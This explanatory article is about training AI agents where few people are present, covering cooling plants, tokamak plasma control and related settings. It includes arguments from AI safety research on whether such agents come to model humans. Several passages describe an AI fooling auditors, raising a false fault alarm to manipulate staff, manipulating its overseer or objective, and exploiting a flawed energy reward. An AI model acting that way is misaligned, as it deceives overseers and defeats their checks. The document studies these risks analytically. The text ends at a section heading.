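# AI trained where few people are present: tokamaks, chip design, cooling plants and automated laboratories

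## What a model of humans is, and why some researchers want AI without one

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or judgement. Chatbots have large ones, because their developers train them on text that people wrote and then on people's opinions of their answers. Some safety researchers want very capable AI with no human model, or as small a one as possible. They could look for it in plants and laboratories where an agent (a system that chooses actions) controls magnets, pumps or robot arms and seldom interacts with people.

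An AI system can learn about people indirectly even in these settings. For example, a controller for an office building's cooling plant might have only temperatures and valve positions as inputs. The load, which is the heat the plant has to remove, rises every Monday morning. If the controller learns to predict that rise, it has learned something about office hours, though no sensor detects people. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The load roughly followed daily and weekly cycles. The sun partly explains the daily cycle. The weather has no seven-day cycle, so the weekly one must come from people, whose bodies, lights and computers all give off heat.

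That agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial: the system tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward. Time runs in steps, five minutes long in this case. At each step the agent receives an observation, here 50 numbers such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It responds with an action, here 12 numbers. Some of them switch equipment on or off, and others are setpoints, target values such as a water temperature that a lower-level controller then tries to hold. Then comes the reward, the number that training pushes up, which Luo and colleagues defined as the energy the plant used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

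$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A standard way to search is to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on. The algorithm then changes the policy so that it takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state, and estimates again. Constraints, which are limits that people or physics set on the actions or their results, narrow the choice: the chiller agent discarded any action that it predicted would break one.

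Nothing in that scheme refers to people, but $Q$ is a forecast, and it is more accurate if it anticipates Monday's crowd. $Q$ can therefore come to reflect people's behavior wherever they affect the reward and leave some sign in the observations. The conditions for this can be made exact in theory.

### Grades of human model, and how the information gets in

Expecting a busy Monday requires much less than understanding people, and it helps to have separate terms for the steps between. The weakest grade is a *human trace*, a regularity in the data that people caused, such as the weekly cycle. An agent can use it without representing anyone, because the function it learns contains no information about whether people or, say, a tide caused the heat.

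A *behavioural model* predicts what people will do, including how they will respond to the agent. The cooling agent would have one if it had learned that when it lets the supply water get a degree too warm, an operator tends to come and switch it off. An operator is a person who runs, supervises, repairs or overrides the system.

A *psychological model* represents what people believe, want or would approve of. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) describes a toy case in which an agent collects apples near a simulated human, who becomes angry if it takes too many and starts taking them back. The agent can turn on an electric fence that scares the human away, but it loses reward at every step the fence is on, so the best strategy is to turn it on only when the human is about to get angry. An agent that plays this well may represent anger, or it may have learned only that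 losses tend to start after a certain number of apples, which would be a behavioural model. There is no sharp line between the grades. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the same point in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), a conversation that Bensinger published. He preferred rating systems from 0 to 10 to giving a yes or no, and thought that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on the task.

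Leakage is information about people that an agent picks up without anyone meaning to teach it. It comes most directly from operators and users, who heat the building, change the schedule or take over the controls. An agent that learns only from its own experience can still learn about people this way.

Artifacts are another route. An artifact is a human-made thing that the agent learns from or acts on, such as a circuit design, a recipe or a control rule. The chiller agent's training began with offline data, records of past operation, and the controller that had been running the plant followed rules that engineers wrote from physics and experience. How much can such leftovers give away? Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, put a robot in a simulated room with an unbroken vase in the middle, where a person called Alice had been walking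 about. The robot's instructions mentioned only a door to reach. Their algorithm considers possible reward functions $\theta$ for Alice and asks how probable each makes the room as it now stands, adding up over every past that could have led there:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past ending in } s_0\mid\theta).$$

The robot walked around an intact vase because the vase was more likely to be intact if Alice disliked breaking vases. In another room, where the robot had no stated task, it inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

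These results deserve somewhat less weight because the researchers gave the algorithm the physics of each room and a hand-made list of features, and designed it to infer preferences. It also missed a vase that was nowhere near Alice's likely path. The experiment shows that a human-made scene contains recoverable information about what its makers wanted, but an agent whose reward has nothing to do with that information may never recover it.

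The last way information about people can reach an agent is through its goal, because people choose the reward and write many of the constraints. Some of the chiller agent's constraints existed to keep the occupants comfortable, and a temperature range that an agent must stay within carries a little information about the occupants' bodies.

### The case for doing without

The fullest statement of the worry about AI that models humans is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most intellectual work. Most safety research of the time had the machine learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant objected that a machine trained this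 way learns how people *evaluate* outcomes, for instance whether they would say yes or no to a description. A system that optimises hard for those evaluations can produce outcomes that people would approve but would not want on reflection.

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, engineers have built an AGI and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends on whether the system has modelled people. If it has modelled transit but not its auditors, a bad design gets through only if it happens to look good. If it has also modelled what auditors approve of, it may have found designs that suit the auditors at the expense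 of the passengers.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of the candidate designs are good, and that auditors pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the system learns what auditors like, so that 90 per cent of its bad designs pass too, that probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.45), or 50 per cent. This was the engineers' estimate before the audit, so they have learned nothing from it, even though the auditors were just as careful.

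Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information the system's outputs share with the auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare the problem to studying past tests instead of the material. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until the oddness stops are also selecting for what looks good. That pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, not throughout the system's own search. The argument also assumes that a good-looking bad design is easier to produce than a good one, and that human judgement is the test. The argument is weaker where engineers can do part of the audit with an energy meter.

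They call their next concern "risk from bugs", meaning that the theory behind an AGI is right but the implementation is wrong. Such mistakes will alter how the system's behaviour depends on the information it holds, so it is better if that information has little to do with human preferences. A flipped sign in the objective, for example, would be a nuisance in a system meant to solve puzzles but a catastrophe in one meant to pursue what people value. A system that accurately encodes people's values also gives outsiders something to threaten. A good psychological model makes manipulation easier too, because it helps a system predict what mistakes its overseers will make and how they will react.

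Two further worries arise only if a model is detailed enough to resemble the people it models. One is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be such a being. The other is that unexpected agents may form, since people pursue goals and a system that predicts them well may end up containing parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling adds only a little to this second risk.

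These arguments give little reason to object to mere traces of human activity in the data. A weekly cycle in the cooling load would not help an AI fool an auditor, and it cannot be mistreated. To manipulate people, an AI needs at least a model of their behaviour, and the audit argument applies only if the AI has some representation of what auditors approve of.

Garrabrant later narrowed the claim about manipulation. In the 2021 conversation he said he worried mainly that overseers looking inside a system could not tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them, and less that modelling would spontaneously turn into manipulation. With decades of work, he thought, they might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. Shah was more hopeful about oversight and wanted to keep it even if that meant some human modelling. Both accepted a distinction that matters for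 machinery: feedback on results, such as whether the design worked, can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on how the system reasoned is full of human judgement, some of which the system will pick up.

Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts about how useful a system without human models would be, and they never claimed that information about people could be excluded completely. Even tasks that seem independent of humans, they wrote, "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". For example, a transit system is hard to specify without describing its passengers, and puzzles carry information about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant also advised deciding early in the design whether to model humans very well or not at all, but the second option can't be fully achieved if some information always leaks. Designers can still influence how much of it reaches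 the system and which grade of human model it amounts to.

### STEM AI and the era of experience

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a way to act on this idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which read what a network computes internally, to check that it wasn't modelling anything outside those subjects. Such a model should be much worse at tricking its overseers because it would lack a detailed picture of human behaviour.

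Hubinger thought that the most capable systems of this type would probably have aims that conflict with people's, and the hope was that the model would never consider people. The sandbox also has a gap, since a model that thinks only about permitted problems could build another model that thinks about other things. In 2021, Shah mostly accepted the safety case for systems somewhat smarter than people, but raised a related objection about far more capable ones. If such a system had goals, it might want resources, and so would have a reason to study the outside world and the people in it, which it could do quickly.

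Silver and Sutton (2025) give a different reason to move away from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating people cannot carry AI far beyond them, and that future agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. They want agents that learn continuously over years, act through sensors and motors as well as dialogue, and reason in ways that need not copy human thought. Above all, they want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A human expert who rates a proposed experiment before anyone has run it can only reward ideas the expert already appreciates, whereas a reward based on the measured strength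 of the resulting material is not limited by the expert's judgment.

Both men have since started companies based on this thesis. David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, is backing that plan. By September the company was worth $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Richard Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to the summary on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

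An agent that learns from experience can still learn from people, though. Silver and Sutton include likes, income, exam results and pain in their list of possible rewards, and their health assistant tracks its user's sleep for months. They also see a safety benefit in an agent that could notice when its behaviour causes human concern or distress and change course. Such an agent needs at least a behavioural model of humans, which Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid, so the two camps disagree about human models even though they agree about human data.

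Physical settings with few people in them appeal both to researchers who want grounded rewards and to those who want AI without a model of humans. The reward can come from an instrument, which makes it grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense and provides the results-based feedback that Shah and Garrabrant thought fairly independent of people. The problems are scientific and technical, as STEM AI requires, and the agent can generate its own data by acting on a simulator or a plant. Silver and Sutton mention data-centre cooling, hardware design, materials science and a robotic arm in a laboratory. The fit with STEM AI is looser, because a working plant has owners, a history and somebody on call, so it is not a sealed sandbox.

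A human-sparse setting is a training environment in which people are rarely present and seldom act on what the agent controls. Four kinds of setting come close to this. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, magnetic fields hold a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles), and the agent adjusts the coils that make the fields. In chip floorplanning, the agent decides where on a chip to place the large blocks of circuitry, usually for circuits that engineers have designed. In cooling and process plants, the agent runs chillers, pumps and valves for people who affect the plant mostly through the load they create. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice, to find a material or molecule that somebody wanted.

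## When a task forces an agent to model the people who affect it

Engineers have asked since at least 1970 whether a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The proven results require a model only for certain kinds of task, and only in as much detail as the task tests. If a model were always required, a good controller for a cooling plant would have to model the people who disturb the plant as well as the pumps, and settings with few people would be of little use to anyone who wants AI without a human model.

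### Regulators that contain a model

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in some state and a regulator that takes some action, which together fix an outcome $z$. Outside disturbances push the system about. At an airport, one of their examples, these include snow, mechanical emergencies and "varying demands", so people were among the disturbances from the start. The regulator does well if the outcome hardly varies, which Conant and Ashby measured by the entropy

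$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k).$$

This is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes scatter.

Their proof starts by supposing that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Moving a little probability from one action to the other can make $z_1$ and $z_2$ more unequal in probability, which always lowers the entropy, so this regulator was not the best possible. The best one may still choose at random among actions that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. That leaves a fixed rule with one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system, because its actions are a mapping of the system's states. They add that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but that those are all "unnecessarily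 complex".

This is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. A regulator that copies the state as its output counts as a model. So does one that does the same thing in every state, such as a controller that runs a cooling plant's two chillers every day of the year, even though nobody could learn anything about the office being cooled by inspecting it. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it never has to infer anything from its sensors.

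Wentworth then worked out the conditions under which a regulator must hold a real model. In his version, the regulator first receives data $X$ and keeps a summary $M$ of it. A second signal later determines which problem the regulator must solve using only $M$ and that signal. He assumes that the regulator's decisions are optimal and that $M$ is as small as optimal decisions allow. The later problems must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states matters in at least one of them. Then $M$ must hold exactly $P(S\mid X)$, the probability of each state $S$ given the data. Less information would cause the regulator to get some later problem wrong, and more would make $M$ larger than necessary. The later problems determine what counts as a state. If every later problem in a cooling plant depends only on how much heat to remove, $M$ holds probabilities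 of heat loads and nothing about who is in the building.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves another variant, in which an observer can always describe a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But a simpler description may fit the same regulator just as well, so the theorem doesn't show what the regulator contains.

Control engineering has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. Their controller has to bring an error to zero in spite of a disturbance, and has to go on doing so when the plant's properties drift a little. The principle is that such a controller must measure the error and must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. A simple case shows why. Let a disturbance $d$ push on a plant that multiplies its input by $P$, and let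 the controller respond to the error $y$ with a counter-push $u=-Cy$. Then

$$y=P(d+u)\quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\frac{P}{1+PC}\,d.$$

For a disturbance that oscillates at one frequency, $P$ and $C$ are complex numbers. Engineers know $P$ only roughly, so the error has to be zero across a range of values of $P$, which requires $C$ to be infinite at that frequency. Physically, the controller contains an oscillator of the same frequency, which any remaining error keeps driving. A constant disturbance has frequency zero, so the oscillator becomes a running total of past errors, which stops changing only when the error is zero.

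Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, extended the result from linear systems to abstract automata, machines that step from state to state. Wonham (2018) asserted that it holds for "a very general class of systems". For nonlinear plants, engineers can build controllers around an internal model under extra conditions on smoothness and stability. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists these conditions.

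Now suppose that people generate the disturbance, as they do when an office fills up on Monday and empties on Friday. To cancel the weekly cycle in the heat exactly, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of seven days, plus faster ones at fractions of a week to reproduce the steep rise on Monday morning. A seven-day tide with the same shape would require the same oscillators, so the principle doesn't require the controller to model anything about the people beyond the heat pattern they produce. The controller needs these oscillators only if the error must be zero, and most buildings can tolerate half a degree. The principle also assumes that the disturbance has its own dynamics, which the controller cannot affect. If the office staff react to what the controller does, that assumption fails and they become part of the system being controlled.

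### What capable agents must have learned

Those theorems concern a perfect regulator with one task, whereas two more recent results from Google DeepMind concern agents that do many tasks well but not perfectly.

The earlier one, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent whose environment changes. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. It predicts what happens if somebody intervenes to set a variable to a new value. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, which serves as the reward. Then the environment shifts, for example because somebody fixes the value of one variable or adds noise to another. The agent has to decide well without retraining, knowing only what the shift was. Its regret $\delta$ is the expected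 utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

Richens and Everitt proved that in almost every task of this kind, one can reconstruct the entire causal graph upstream of the utility, with its probabilities, from the policy of an agent that decides optimally under all such shifts. The graph includes variables that the agent never observes. The method is to mix shifts in varying proportions and find the mixtures at which the agent switches decisions. Two decisions must be equally good at each switch, which determines the unknown probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.

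This model has to include people if their behaviour affects the utility. Suppose a cooling agent is told that staff now work from home on Fridays, or that a night shift starts next week, and it keeps performing well without retraining. It must have learned how schedules affect attendance and how attendance affects heat, which is already a simple behavioural model. If it must also cope with changes in what people believe, such as a false rumour that the building closes at noon, it needs a psychological model as well. This conclusion is strong because it assumes that the agent is robust to interventions on every variable, which is an enormous demand. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to a narrower range of interventions to reveal a less complete model. Ordinary years of plant operation require very little of this robustness.

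Richens and Everitt's theorems also exclude any task in which the agent's decision affects utility by changing the environment. The theorems cover forecasting tomorrow's load, but not most control tasks or any case in which occupants react to the agent. They think the proofs would extend to the excluded tasks.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their surroundings. Here the environment is a set of states, and $p$ is the probability that a given action $a$ in a given state $s$ leads to a given next state $s'$. The number of states is finite, the agent sees the state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. It receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one", and may also get a choice between two sequences. For every such goal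 its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone one can then compute an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability, with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

One can estimate the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by offering the agent a bet. The agent has to try $a$ in $s$ a fixed number of times, and must commit at the outset to either "at most $k$ of these tries will lead to $s'$" or "more than $k$ will". A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. Raising $k$ until the agent changes its choice shows roughly how many successes it acts as if it expects, and dividing that by the number of tries gives the estimate. If the true probability is 0.2 and the agent always does as well as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.18 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for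 goals of 101. If the agent manages only half the best possible success rate on the 101-step goals, the error is still at most 0.08.

The proof applies to people as well as physics. If one of the states is "the staff have opened the windows", an agent that can reach long sequences of goals involving that state must have learned how likely each of its actions is to bring it about. The assumptions fit people rather badly, though. Probabilities are assumed never to change, but they do when staff lose patience over the years, and every state is assumed to remain reachable, which fails when a tenant moves out for good. The bound also allows large relative errors for rare events, so a very capable agent can still know next to nothing about something that people do once in ten years.

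Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that agents that plan only one step ahead don't need such a model. If every goal must be met immediately after the agent's first action, an agent can be optimal even though its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. For agents that plan further ahead, the first theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. In experiments with 20 random states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities could be reconstructed even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

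The 2025 theorem does not cover agents that cannot see the whole state, and a controller usually cannot fully observe the people who affect it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such agents, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. (An agent with a $\delta$ of one half could answer every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.) The goals in his theorem still refer to hidden states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. He concedes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world if its goals refer only to what it observes. This matters a great deal for plants and laboratories, where people are mostly out of the sensors' view and the reward comes from an instrument.

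*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average, and allows for hidden states. Its argument is based on bets. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent whose success rate is 5 per cent below the best possible chooses the wrong side only 7.5 per cent of the time. So if two different pasts call for opposite bets, an agent that bets this well must have a memory that distinguishes them. For example, an agent that bets well on tomorrow's heat must remember whether today is Thursday or Friday. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

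### When a person is worth observing or influencing

A controller in a particular plant has one reward and a few dozen actions, so the theorems about general agents apply to it only loosely. A more practical method is to draw a causal influence diagram of the situation. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, its reward and each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes.

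*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves which incentives can be identified from such a diagram. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could get more reward by observing it before deciding. This is possible only if the variable still carries information about the reward once the agent's decision and its other observations are known. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can raise its reward by influencing that variable, which requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. The diagrams show that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is.

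In an invented example, an office needs two chillers on 251 working days a year, and one on 104 weekend days and 10 weekday holidays. Each evening the controller decides how many to run the next day. It must always run enough, and running a second chiller on a day that needs only one wastes 100 kWh.

| What the controller has to go on | Days with a needless second chiller | Waste per year |
|---|---|---|
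| Nothing, so it always runs two | 114 | 11,400 kWh |
| The day of the week | 10 | 1,000 kWh |
| The day of the week and a list of holidays | 0 | 0 kWh |
| All that, and what the staff think and want | 0 | 0 kWh |

Knowing the day of the week saves 10,400 kWh a year, and knowing the holidays saves another 1,000. More information would save nothing further, and the controller has not had to model anyone. In the diagram, arrows run from the calendar to attendance, from attendance to heat, and from heat to waste. The calendar determines everything after it, so once the controller has the calendar, attendance has no value of information, and neither do the thoughts of the people attending. A real office would be less predictable. On a Friday after a Thursday holiday, for example, half the staff might stay at home. A forecast of attendance would then be useful, but the controller could make one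 from the records of earlier years. There is also no arrow from the chillers to attendance, so although a plant rewarded for using less energy would receive more reward if everybody went home, it has no way to make them leave.

Suppose the controller may now run a single chiller on a working day, which saves 100 kWh but leaves the rooms warm. The staff put up with one warm day, but after two in a row they plug in portable coolers, which use 300 kWh on the next working day whatever the plant does that day. A controller that considers only one day at a time will run a single chiller every working day. Over 251 working days it saves 25,100 kWh, but the coolers run on 249 of those days and use 74,700 kWh, so the office uses 49,600 kWh more overall. A controller that plans further ahead leaves the rooms warm only every other working day. It saves 12,600 kWh over 126 warm days, and nobody plugs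 in a cooler.

The calendar is no longer enough to predict what the staff do, because their behaviour now depends on what the controller did earlier. To find the better plan, the controller must in effect have learned that staff bring out the coolers after two warm days, which is a model of their behaviour. The diagram also has a new chain from the decision through the staff to the reward, so the controller has an instrumental control incentive on the staff's behaviour. It manages them in a small way, by avoiding the second warm day that would lead them to bring out the coolers.

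Still, the controller doesn't need psychology to do this. The staff might be annoyed, or they might be following a printed rule that lets anyone collect a cooler from reception after two warm days. The controller's best plan is the same in both cases. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) shows more generally that a planner can merge all models of another agent that predict the same behaviour without changing its solution. Planning theory has long included both kinds of model. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) separates simple "subintentional" models of other agents from "intentional" ones, which treat the other agent as a rational being with its own beliefs and preferences.

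A psychological model becomes useful when the same history can lead to different behaviour because people believe different things. For example, staff might tolerate four warm days if they think a machine has broken down, but only one if they think management is saving money. The controller could learn a separate rule for each sign of a breakdown, such as an email to all staff or a repair van in the car park. If there are many such signs, and new ones keep appearing, it is more efficient to represent the belief once and predict behaviour from it. The controller could then also gain by influencing the belief, for instance by raising a false fault alarm, and the worries about manipulation would apply in full.

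Research on models of other minds suggests that this threshold is fairly high. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) compared ways of predicting how people with incomplete information would find their way through a grid world. Good predictions required a fairly accurate model of each person's beliefs, but a model that covered every possible state of mind at once soon required too much computation and was not necessarily more accurate. The paper proposes starting with simple models and switching to richer ones only when the simple ones stop predicting well. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*, simulated a population of players in a game whose stakes rise each round. Strategies that involve reasoning about the other player's beliefs came to dominate if the players reasoned imperfectly and were uncertain about higher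 gains to come. It is hard to find conditions like those of this two-player contest in a chiller plant.

Designers can also remove the incentive. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest a reward based on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. In the office, designers could base the controller's penalty on the energy that staff would use if unprovoked. The controller would then have no reason to model the staff or influence them, but it would also have no reason to avoid provoking them, so it would leave the rooms warm every day and lose 49,600 kWh. A better remedy here is to forbid more than one warm day in a row. The engineers use their own model of the staff to write that constraint, and the controller only has to obey it.

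### Fixed goals and interpreted goals

People also choose the reward, but whether this gives an agent a reason to model them depends on how the goal reaches the agent. The engineers behind the campus chiller agent chose to reward low energy use. Once they had fixed the formula, the reward depended on the electricity meters and no longer on the engineers, so knowing more about what they wanted could not earn the agent more reward. This would be true even if the formula were wrong. If the engineers had forgotten to count the pumps' electricity, an agent that understood what they wanted would earn no more than one that didn't, and the surest way to a high reward would be to shift work onto the pumps.

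A reward can be a number without being fixed in this sense. If a supervisor marks the plant out of ten every evening, the reward depends on a new judgement each time. The agent's actions then affect its reward through her, as they do through the staff with their portable coolers.

A goal stated in words gives an agent reason to model the person who wrote it. Suppose the agent is told to keep the offices comfortable over the holidays without wasting energy, and it does well if it does what the writer meant. The writer may or may not have been thinking of the caretaker, who works through the holidays in one room on the ground floor. In the diagram, the writer's intention influences both the instruction and the reward, but the agent sees only the instruction. The intention therefore has value of information, and a representation of someone's intention is by definition a psychological model.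 How detailed that model has to be depends on how much the instruction leaves open, which is very little for an instruction like "Hold the supply water at seven degrees".

Varying an agent's goals isn't enough to force it to model people. The agents in the 2025 theorem receive a new goal for every task, but each goal is written in a formal language and has only one reading, so the agents don't have to work out what an author meant. The same is true if a fixed program translates an English sentence into a formula and scores the agent by the formula.

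An agent has a reason to model the people who set its goals if they revise those goals soon enough to matter. For example, an engineer might tighten the temperature limits after any week with more than five complaints, and the tighter limits might require more energy for the rest of the year. An agent that plans over the whole year would gain by keeping weekly complaints to five or fewer. To anticipate an entirely new rule, it would need some idea of what the engineer is trying to achieve. Everitt and colleagues connect this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward. In their terms, such a system has an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour.

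The agent's designers partly control how far ahead it looks by setting the discount factor. With five-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one day away counts for about 5.5 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward one week away for about two billionths. An agent trained with these settings gains practically nothing by anticipating an engineer who revises its goal once a month.

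## Plasma control in tokamaks

The plasma in a tokamak can escape control within a few thousandths of a second, so nobody can help the controller while it works. Inside the tokamak's ring-shaped vessel, the plasma is hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse when they collide, releasing energy. Touching the wall would cool the plasma and damage the vessel, so magnetic fields have to hold the plasma in place. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that one set of coils and an electric current in the plasma together make the field lines spiral around the ring. A second set, the poloidal field coils, positions the plasma and shapes its cross-section.

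A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the magnetic field pushes it further the same way. In one experiment described below, the drift would have nearly tripled in less than a thousandth of a second without correction. Losing control of the plasma can lead to a disruption, a sudden collapse that may damage the machine. Physicists run tokamaks in pulses, also called shots or discharges, which last a second or two on a small machine.

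Conventionally, engineers calculate coil currents in advance. They then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape, which must not interfere with one another. The shape loop needs a running estimate of the plasma's outline, because no sensor measures it directly. Engineers have to redo much of this work for each new shape.

### One network for nineteen coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced all these loops with one neural network. DeepMind collaborated on the work with the Swiss Plasma Center, whose tokamak, TCV, has a vessel 1.5 metres high. Most later work in the field started from this paper.

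The network's inputs are magnetic measurements and targets. TCV supplies 34 measurements from wire loops, 38 from field probes and 19 coil currents, plus the difference between two of those currents. The targets are the desired plasma current and up to 32 points on the plasma's desired outline, sometimes with extra features of the shape. The network outputs a voltage for each of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. The control computer has 50 millionths of a second for each calculation.

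The policy learned in a simulator called FGE, which assumes that magnetic force and plasma pressure balance at every moment,

$$\mathbf{J}\times\mathbf{B}=\nabla p,$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the current density, $\mathbf{B}$ the magnetic field and $p$ the pressure. FGE treats the total plasma current as the current in a simple circuit and leaves out how heat spreads through the plasma. Every simulated pulse started from a plasma state that the researchers had reconstructed from a real one. For each pulse they drew new values for the plasma's resistivity, its pressure and how sharply its current peaks in the middle, within ranges taken from TCV experiments. The policy never received these values, so it had to cope with all of them. The researchers also imitated the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies.

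Training used maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an algorithm that trains two networks together. The critic estimates $Q$, the expected return from an action, and the actor is the policy. The critic is used only in training and has a memory, so it can infer hidden properties such as resistivity from the plasma's past behaviour. Giving it a memory helped more than making it several times larger. The actor, which controls the tokamak, has no memory and is small enough to run in real time. With 5,000 simulators running at once, training usually took one to three days.

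The reward has to combine many aims in one number. For each aim, the program converts the gap between target and result into a score between 0 and 1, and then merges the scores with a formula that favours the worst. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one such formula, which for equally weighted scores $x_i$ is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

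With $\alpha=-5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.33, where a plain average would give 0.6. Raising the weaker score to 0.4 lifts the reward to 0.44. Raising the stronger score to 1.0 instead lowers the reward slightly, to 0.32, because the formula then gives that score less weight. The simulated pulse stops, with a large penalty, if the plasma crosses a limit such as the maximum current in a coil.

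On TCV, the standard controller formed each plasma and then handed it to the learned policy, whose weights were fixed. In the first test, the policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma and moved it ten centimetres. It then formed an X-point, a point where the poloidal field vanishes and escaping particles can be steered away from the main wall, before returning the plasma to its starting state. Its typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres that Degrave and colleagues had considered reasonable.

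Another policy held a plasma nearly twice as tall as it was wide, and another held a "snowflake" with two X-points, which it moved from 34 centimetres apart to 6.6. A third kept two separate plasmas, called "droplets", in the vessel for a fifth of a second. The researchers rewarded steady positions and rising currents for the droplets but did not specify their shapes.

### What a better simulator score is worth

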